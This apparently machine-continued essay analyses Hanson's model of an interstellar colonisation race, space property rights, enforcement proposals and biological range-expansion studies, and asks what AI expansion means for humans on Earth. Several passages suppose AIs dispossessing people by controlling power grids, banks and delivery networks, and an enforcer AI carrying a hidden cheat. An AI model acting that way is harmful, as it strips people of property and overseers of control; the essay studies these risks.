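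Suppose a group leaves at half the speed of light, and ten years later the government sends ships at nine-tenths. The ships catch the group 22.5 years after it left, about eleven light years from home. If technology has nearly stopped improving and the government's ships travel at 51% of light speed, they catch the group 510 years after it left. The group could settle at a star long before then, and Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take.

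Together with the 1998 result, this suggests that the race would be hard to control. While growth at home is fast, few colonists want to leave, and the centre can catch those who do. Once growth slows, leaving becomes worthwhile and pursuit becomes difficult, so rules made in response to the first large exodus would probably come too late.

Hanson listed three requirements for selection among colonists: personalities that stay stable from one generation to the next, many generations, and enough variety. AI copies would easily meet the first but might fail the third, since selection has no effect among identical copies. But Hanson thought that if even one or two of the first groups were determined to win, their descendants could fill the frontier after enough generations of competition.

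Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that, in a million years, his assumptions would describe at least 5% of humanity's descendants well. That estimate covers all his assumptions together, including slow-changing technology and costly invasions, and it concerns colonists near the frontier. It isn't the chance that AIs will use up Earth before leaving. Earth could fill up without any interstellar race. He said he wrote the chapter to describe this future, not to praise it or warn against it.

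### Could anyone enforce a claim to a star?

Hanson's race depends on nobody being able to enforce property rights in empty stars. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi considers how competition might lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen, and uses Hanson's colonists as one example. Assadi names three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, and a military advantage for defenders so large that groups could safely ignore their competitors.

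No government has ever ruled the whole world, though political units have tended to grow larger. A burst of economic growth could produce a world government. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump by a country that already produces 15% might leave it with nearly everything. But even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the future, and the race could begin after it fell. Assadi notes that AI might help a government last longer, because software officials need not die and engineers could reset them if their goals drifted.

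Independent groups sometimes manage shared resources without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They monitored the spots themselves. That works when a fisher can see who is in his spot, but if a colonist took someone else's star, the owner wouldn't hear about it for years.

A defensive advantage protects only those who have already arrived. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept a way of life that farmers had displaced on the mainland. In Hanson's model, too, established colonies can defend themselves with few resources. The race still happens because empty stars have no defenders, and strong defence makes arriving first more valuable. Strong defence would protect humans on Earth less than it would protect a distant colony, because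 AIs would already be living on Earth.

Assadi combines the three by multiplying the chances that each will be missing. If each had a 60% chance of existing even when the others did not, there would be a 6.4% chance that all three were missing. So to rule out an uncontrolled race, a person has to be very confident in at least one of them.

Other writers want the rules in place before anyone can break them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating celestial bodies but has no system for allotting them. MacAskill and Moorhouse list races for resources beyond Earth among the challenges that advanced AI would bring, and recommend starting work now on a legal framework for claims to those resources. *Space governance*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends deciding in advance how to allocate property in space and resolve disputes over it. It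 describes a long delay in space activity as hard to achieve, because companies and governments have strong reasons to go ahead.

*How to make the future better* suggests agreements that would take effect only after a specific event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such agreements more easily because they would give up nothing at first. But a 1% threshold would leave little time, since a space economy that doubled every year would grow from there to the present size of Earth's in less than seven years.

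Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to enforce rules without a distant government. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI with enough power to overrule the colonists. The AI would stop them from seizing other people's stars or building weapons that threatened everyone, and it would require every new probe to carry a copy of itself. It could also enforce limits on racing, so nobody would gain by using more resources to go slightly faster.

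The essay's main argument is about delay. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did by ship between England and Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star would take about seventeen times as long. An enforcer would also have to leave no later than the first probe able to win a race, or it might never catch up.

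The proposal could make a bad set of rules permanent, and a flaw shared by every copy of the enforcer would affect every colony. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless engineers could guarantee that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Assadi describes a 2015 contest that shows how hard such guarantees are. Programmers had to write software for checking that a country had dismantled its nuclear warheads, but hide a cheat in the code. The winning program looked legitimate and could count an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead. Rival groups that built an enforcer together would have to worry that one of them had hidden a similar cheat.

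One group might also become so powerful within the solar system that it had no rivals. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant expected that a single country or company might outgrow the rest by taking the resources of space first. Another guessed that growth on Earth alone could have the same effect. Either path would prevent Hanson's race, but human owners would then depend on the winner to respect their property.

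### One long voyage instead of many short ones

Hanson's colonists cross the galaxy in short hops. At 20 light years a hop, a lineage would found about 5,000 successive colonies to cross 100,000 light years, which gives selection many generations to act. He assumed that no seed could travel a million light years quickly and reliably in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed launching probes from the solar system straight to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would then copy itself and send the copies to the stars around it. With so few generations, the colonists' behaviour would depend much more on what the people or AIs who launched the first probes wanted.

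Which picture is right depends partly on the danger from dust. Sandberg found that a few probes are enough to make one arrival likely up to a certain distance, beyond which the number needed rises sharply. Nobody knows that distance for a real ship, because it depends on how many large grains float between the stars and how well engineers can shield against them.

The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* argues that competition would return even if long voyages were possible. A probe that stays dormant all the way to a galaxy arrives at one point and must spread out from there. A fleet that gathered material and copied itself in flight would reach the whole galaxy at once, so it could take most of the stars even if it had left ten thousand years later. The fleet's crews would then compete to go faster, and they would burn much of the matter they passed as fuel.

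One commenter objected that a fast ship can't just pick up material on the way, because it would have to bring the material up to its own speed or stop to collect it. The commenter added that going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes far more energy for a tiny gain. The faster ship needs about 3.5 times as much energy, but over a million light years it arrives about 9,000 years earlier, which could be worth the extra energy in a race where the first to land keeps everything. The post's author accepted that ships might have to stop for fuel, and expected competition to favour those that stopped least often.

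### Does the richest group win?

Sandberg also considered two groups racing from the same solar system with the same technology. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins every star, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The poorer group's best hope is to surprise its rivals, for instance by launching secretly before they are ready. An AI company that expected such a race would have a strong reason to outgrow its competitors while industry was still mostly on Earth. Land and copper owned by humans would be among the first things it bid for.

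A group can also lose the race by spending its wealth on speed too early. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources sends probes directly to a destination 200 light years away. They travel at 83% of light speed and arrive after 240 years. The other group can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct trip would take about 360 years. Instead, it first gathers resources from nearby stars, then pools them for a faster launch and arrives after 214 years. To win, it has to gather for at least seven years but no more than forty. The richer group could have won by doing the same. Hanson's colonists build up resources before flying on for a similar reason, but at one star instead of several.

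How much of the home system the racers would use up depends on whether putting more resources into ships keeps winning them more stars. Suppose two groups each own half of the solar system, and each wins a share of the other stars in proportion to the resources it puts into ships. If those stars are worth more than two solar systems in total, each group does best by using everything it has. Each would then get half of the stars, the same as if both had used only a token amount. The groups would use up Earth too, unless they could agree to stop.

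Sandberg thinks that putting more resources into the race would soon bring no further advantage. Gas between the stars hits a fast ship like a beam of radiation, and a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. If engineers could turn matter entirely into energy, the mass of one solar system could send 540 billion tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to each of $10^{15}$ stars, far more than anyone would need. He therefore expects the race to waste little, except where rivals have reached the speed limit and launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of winning.

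He warns against relying on this, because groups that lose touch before agreeing on rules could still waste a great deal. Forethought says it is unclear how large the waste would be, since nobody knows how quickly colonists could extract most of a star's energy. If Sandberg is right, AIs could leave for the stars without using much of the solar system. Earth would lose little to the race, but the AIs that stayed behind would still want its land and power.

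## What happens to the regions behind the frontier?

Colonists racing to reach new stars would pass through each system in a few decades. Nearly all of colonised space would eventually lie behind them, in what is called the settled interior. Earth would be part of the interior from the beginning, because the expansion would start here. Earth's fate would therefore depend less on the racers than on who stayed behind.

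### Wreckage or regrowth

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson wrote that if colonists cared only about reaching the leading edge, there would be little to see in the interior long after the wave had passed. Those who fell behind would take ever bigger gambles to catch up and would refuse to settle where growth was slow. Most oases would hold failed seeds and empty colonies, with none of the best resources left. Hanson compared this to a forest after a fast wildfire, which burns the kindling to ash but leaves the tree trunks. In his 1998 paper, the resources left behind include most of a star's light and mass, which may take too long to collect.

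Hanson also argued in 1998 that colonists would miss some oases. As a region fills up, more seeds reach oases that are already occupied, and eventually the few free ones are not worth the seeds lost. He suggested that a wave of aliens might have missed our solar system in this way, which would explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight. Our own colonists could not miss Earth, because they would start here.

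Even a few people staying behind could make the interior look quite different. A few colonists at every oasis would soon develop it, and if they remained at only some oases, their descendants could send seeds to the empty ones nearby. Selection at the frontier only weakly disfavors leaving people behind, since a colony that leaves a tiny share of its resources with them hardly slows down. Hanson therefore thought it likely that some would stay and that the interior would become "lively and full".

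Even colonists who cared only about the race might leave something behind. Hanson calculated the best share of a colony's capital to keep working when the main fleet departs:

$$\frac{K}{R} = \frac{\gamma'/\gamma}{R\,g'(R)}$$

Here $K$ is the capital left behind, $R$ the resources the colony has used so far, $g(R)$ its growth rate and $\gamma$ the yearly rate at which delay reduces a launch's value. The top of the fraction is how quickly $\gamma$ changes, and the bottom is how sharply growth slows as the colony uses more resources. Suppose $\gamma$ falls by 1% a year, and growth drops from one doubling a year to one every ten years while the resources used double. The colony should then leave about 1% of its capital behind. After about 66 years of doubling every ten years, that remnant would be as large as the capital that left.

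A slower wave of colonists with different tastes might also follow and use what the racers left. Hanson did not model this, but he noted that a wave moving at much less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach much less than half as much space. A second wave would not help Earth if it also set out from the solar system.

In Hanson's model, the first settlers at an oasis can hold it indefinitely, so a region's character depends on whom the racers leave there. Selection has little influence on that choice, and Hanson called the resulting behaviour "somewhat arbitrary". For example, a region would become gardens or mines depending on whether the racers left gardeners or miners at each star.

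On Earth, people would live among the AIs throughout the expansion. If every AI used the best ore and then left, humans would have poorer mines, though they might inherit a lot of scrap metal, and the machines' waste heat would end. If a thousandth of the machines stayed and doubled every year, they would regain their old numbers in about ten years, much as births replaced most of Europe's emigrants. So even if nearly all the AIs left, the relief would last only if the rest did not multiply.

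### Would the defender's advantage protect humans?

In Hanson's scenario, the first settlers are safe because attacking a developed oasis costs more than the attacker could gain. A kilogram travelling at half the speed of light carries about four million megawatt-hours of energy, which would cost $116 million at $30 per megawatt-hour. At that speed, a thousand-tonne invasion fleet would need as much energy as humanity now uses in about 22 years, not counting the fuel to slow down. The defenders can build their weapons on site. Hanson thought long-range weapons might be cheap, but an attacker who destroyed an oasis could not use its resources.

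Sandberg gives another reason to treat claimed resources as safe. A group that can turn matter into energy can burn what it owns instead of surrendering it, so an invader would end up with a loss. This threat deters only invaders who want the resources, and a group that wanted to eliminate a rival might attack anyway.

Distance and the threat of destroying resources would do little to protect humans on Earth. An AI in a Texas data centre would not have to cross light years to seize a neighbouring farm. AIs that ran power grids, banks and delivery networks might not need weapons, because they could cut people off from electricity, money and goods. A farmer could threaten to ruin her soil, but that wouldn't deter an AI that wanted the land for solar panels. Threatening to destroy chip factories and power lines would work better while AIs still depended on them, although carrying out the threat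 would also cut off people's own electricity.

The defender's advantage would protect whoever controlled the solar system when colonists came back from other stars. That would be good for humans if they still owned Earth, but if AIs had already dispossessed them, the advantage would make it very hard for anyone outside to help.

### Could the interior stay untouched?

When Hanson announced his 1998 paper on a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned how many colonists would have to race. Dai suggested that colonists with shared ancestors might hold large stretches of the wave, so that property rights would be violated only at the borders between stretches. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, answered that colonists in each region would still fear falling too far behind neighbouring regions.

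Dai (1998), under the same title, asked whether that pressure would matter anywhere except at the borders. If each region concentrated its resources there, its interior might stay "relatively untouched". Hanson (1998) replied that he doubted this would last very long, though someone would need to work out a model to be sure.

If one group holds a square patch of the frontier 1,000 light years across, and a flight covers 20 light years, about 92% of the patch is more than one flight from any neighbour, which supports Dai. But if the neighbours travel 1% faster, their ships can cover 1,010 light years on a diagonal while the group moves forward 1,000. This takes them $\sqrt{1010^2 - 1000^2}$, or about 142, light years sideways into the group's path. With such neighbours on both sides, the group would lose its whole stretch of frontier after advancing about 3,500 light years. A group that wanted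 to stay at the frontier could not relax anywhere along it, as Hanson feared.

Dai's idea is more plausible for places that the frontier has already passed, because no neighbour can overtake them. But if several groups left the solar system and each took a different part of the sky, their territories would all meet at the Sun, and Earth would be next to every border. Earth would be deep inside a single group's territory only if one group, or a firm alliance, controlled the whole solar system.

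A participant in the discussion predicted that "squatters" would soon follow the pioneers, some of them descended from pioneers whose behaviour had mutated. Hanson (1998) found this plausible but had not modelled it, and he was unsure how much such colonists would mutate.

Hanson was more definite about our own solar system in *Are We Homer to the Galactic Donut?* (1999), a reply to the suggestion that advanced societies restrain themselves, as people often do today when they could strip-mine or pollute. He agreed that some restraint makes competitive sense, but thought that some is sentimental and puts those who practise it at a disadvantage, as does using resources too aggressively. Given two thousand years, he expected competition to turn nearly all accessible matter into "useful artifacts", except perhaps the interiors of the Sun and planets. There would be very few parks that were not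 also useful in other ways, and little sunlight would escape unused if energy was valuable.

This forecast is informal and has no model behind it, but it counts against the separation view because it concerns our own solar system and does not depend on a race to other stars. Earth might still survive as a park if rich owners, human or AI, paid more for living forests than solar companies would pay for the land. Tenants would be safe only if those owners also wanted them there.

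### What colonists lose by caring about more than speed

Hanson's wreckage scenario assumes that the colonists want only to expand. In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that colonists with other aims could keep up. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding into an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The "Locusts" care only about expanding, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. Shulman expected the two to claim nearly equal shares, because the Eudaimonians could expand just as fast until they had reached the most distant galaxies, and only then spend resources on happy lives.

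Shulman's reasoning is that storing a set of values would add very little mass to a probe. A probe that can build a new colony has to carry an advanced AI, star maps and a vast library of engineering. An instruction to create good lives later might add a billionth to the data. Most of the probe's mass would be engines, fuel, shielding and construction equipment, so Shulman guessed that the extra data might slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by about a hundredth of a light year, which is far less than the differences that chance would produce.

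The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, so the race ends before that small penalty matters. In an infinite universe without this limit, the Locusts would eventually get ahead and surround their rivals. The reward for wasting resources also shrinks as the reachable galaxies fill up, and someone who has settled the last available star gains nothing by burning it to launch more ships.

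Hanson accepted that this could work if the colonists first competed as aggressively as everyone else, but he thought such patience would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient person.

The argument shows that values can survive a race, but not that places can. An instruction to protect forests weighs almost nothing, but leaving a forest standing means giving up the land under it during the race. The invented colony from Hanson's race gives a rough idea of the loss. It grows for 20 years, flies 20 light years at half the speed of light and lands every 65 years.

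| Share of resources kept back at every star | Loss of speed | Distance travelled before the lineage is one flight behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | about 70,000 light years |
| 50% | 2% | about 1,000 light years |

A lineage that cared about preserving places could therefore set aside 1% of almost every system it settled as a park and stay competitive across most of the galaxy. This fits Hanson's claim that selection against staying behind is weak.

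Earth is harder to spare than an ordinary 1%, because all the industry begins there. Patient racers might therefore use Earth first and restore it later. That might satisfy a group that valued happy lives wherever they were lived, but it would not help the people living on Earth in the meantime.

### Toads at the front, hungry cells in the core

When a population expands, the individuals that travel farthest in each generation end up together at the edge, where they breed with one another, and their offspring set out from there. Biologists call this spatial sorting. It is similar to the selection in Hanson's model, and biologists can measure it.

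The cane toad is one of the best-studied cases. People brought this South American species to Hawaii in 1932, and from there to north-eastern Australia in 1935, to eat insects that damaged crops. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combines 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads in French Guiana, Hawaii and Australia. As the toads spread west across tropical Australia, the distance they moved each day rose from about 20 metres to 200, and the front sped up from less than 15 kilometres a year to more than 50. Toads in French Guiana, part of the native range, move as little as those in Australia's long-settled areas, so the toads at the front are the ones that changed. Offspring raised in captivity inherit the difference, which points to evolution.

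Toads did not always get faster at an open frontier. Those that spread south along Australia's east coast met colder nights and did not start to travel farther each day. Neither did the toads in Hawaii, where there was much less empty land. Racers might also not get faster where good stars were scarce or conditions varied a lot.

Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, tested the same idea in a laboratory. They let flour beetles spread along 60 rows of linked boxes for eight generations. In some rows, they shuffled the beetles among the boxes each generation, without changing how many were in each box, so that fast beetles could not gather at the edge. The unshuffled populations spread 6% faster. When the boxes were uncrowded, descendants of their edge beetles dispersed 92% more than descendants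 of beetles from the core.

Edge beetles also multiplied 9.9% more slowly than the shuffled ones, most likely because harmful genes had become common by chance in the small groups at the edge. The distance spread varied almost twice as much from row to row in the unshuffled populations as in the shuffled ones, so luck had a large influence on which traits the beetles at the front carried.

In theory, crowding is strongest in the core behind the frontier, so selection there should favour individuals that do well when resources are short. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, studied this with *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. They let it spread through linked containers for 24 days, or more than 100 doublings. At the edge, cells swam 30% faster by the end, and dispersal rose from less than 1% to about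 20%. Cells from the core moved less but ate more, and grew faster on the same amount of food.

The core ended up with fewer cells than the edge because its heavy feeders had used up so much of the food. The core's cells were less densely packed but still short of food. The number of AIs near Earth might also be a misleading measure of the pressure they put on people. A modest number of AIs that had become very good at using land and power could leave tenants with less than a larger number of wasteful ones would.

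### Selection among exact copies

AIs could copy their values exactly, whereas toads and beetles pass on a mixture of two parents' genes, with occasional errors. This difference affects how far the biological evidence applies to AIs.

Much of the change in these animals probably came from sorting existing differences, and little from new mutations. *Spatial ecology of cane toads (Rhinella marina) in their native range* reports that toads in French Guiana already differed in how straight they travelled, and travelling straighter helped the Australian toads to spread. A lineage of identical AIs has no such differences to sort, so the race could not gradually turn it from patient to reckless.

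Keeping the copies identical would take few resources. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during a flight. An AI that fills a trillion bytes would arrive with about eight million errors. If the ship carried seven copies and its computer used the majority value for each bit, the chance of even one error would be less than one in three billion, provided that errors in the copies were independent.

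Selection could still act between lineages. If a hundred companies each sent out a different AI, the fastest would gradually take over the leading edge. This might happen sooner than it did with fast toads, because a fast AI does not have to mix its traits with those of a slower mate. Change would stop when only one lineage was left. The winning lineage's values would depend on what its makers had chosen, and partly on luck, as with the beetles.

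Exact copying also does not protect values that someone decides to change. Companies retrain their AIs, and AIs that learn from experience may come to disagree with copies that had different experiences. Hanson listed drift in colonists' preferences among the questions he left open. Colonists could prevent drift by forbidding all changes, but then they could not correct mistakes.

Copies with identical values may behave differently in different places. Shine and colleagues note that all cane toads can travel quickly, but most do so only in certain conditions, while those at the tropical front do so whenever they can. A lineage of AIs could similarly race at the frontier and look after a park at home. So fast, wasteful colonists a thousand light years away would be poor evidence of how their copies on Earth behave.

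### Competition at home

Frontier selection would also come too late to determine what happens to Earth. If 65 years passed between one landing and the next, a hundred generations of colonies would take 6,500 years and end about 2,000 light years away. The AIs that compete with people for land would have stayed here and not gone through that selection. Hanson's race therefore gives no reason to expect AIs near Earth either to be ruthless or to move out.

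Competition on Earth could shape AIs much sooner. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size and there is still room to grow. One doubles every year. The other leaves some land and power to people, which slows its growth by 10%, so it doubles nine times in ten years. After ten years it would be half the size of its rival, and after 33 years a tenth. It would have less and less influence over what happened to the land, and its rival could outbid it for farms they both wanted. A government could remove the faster company's advantage by requiring both to leave the same amount of land and power to people.
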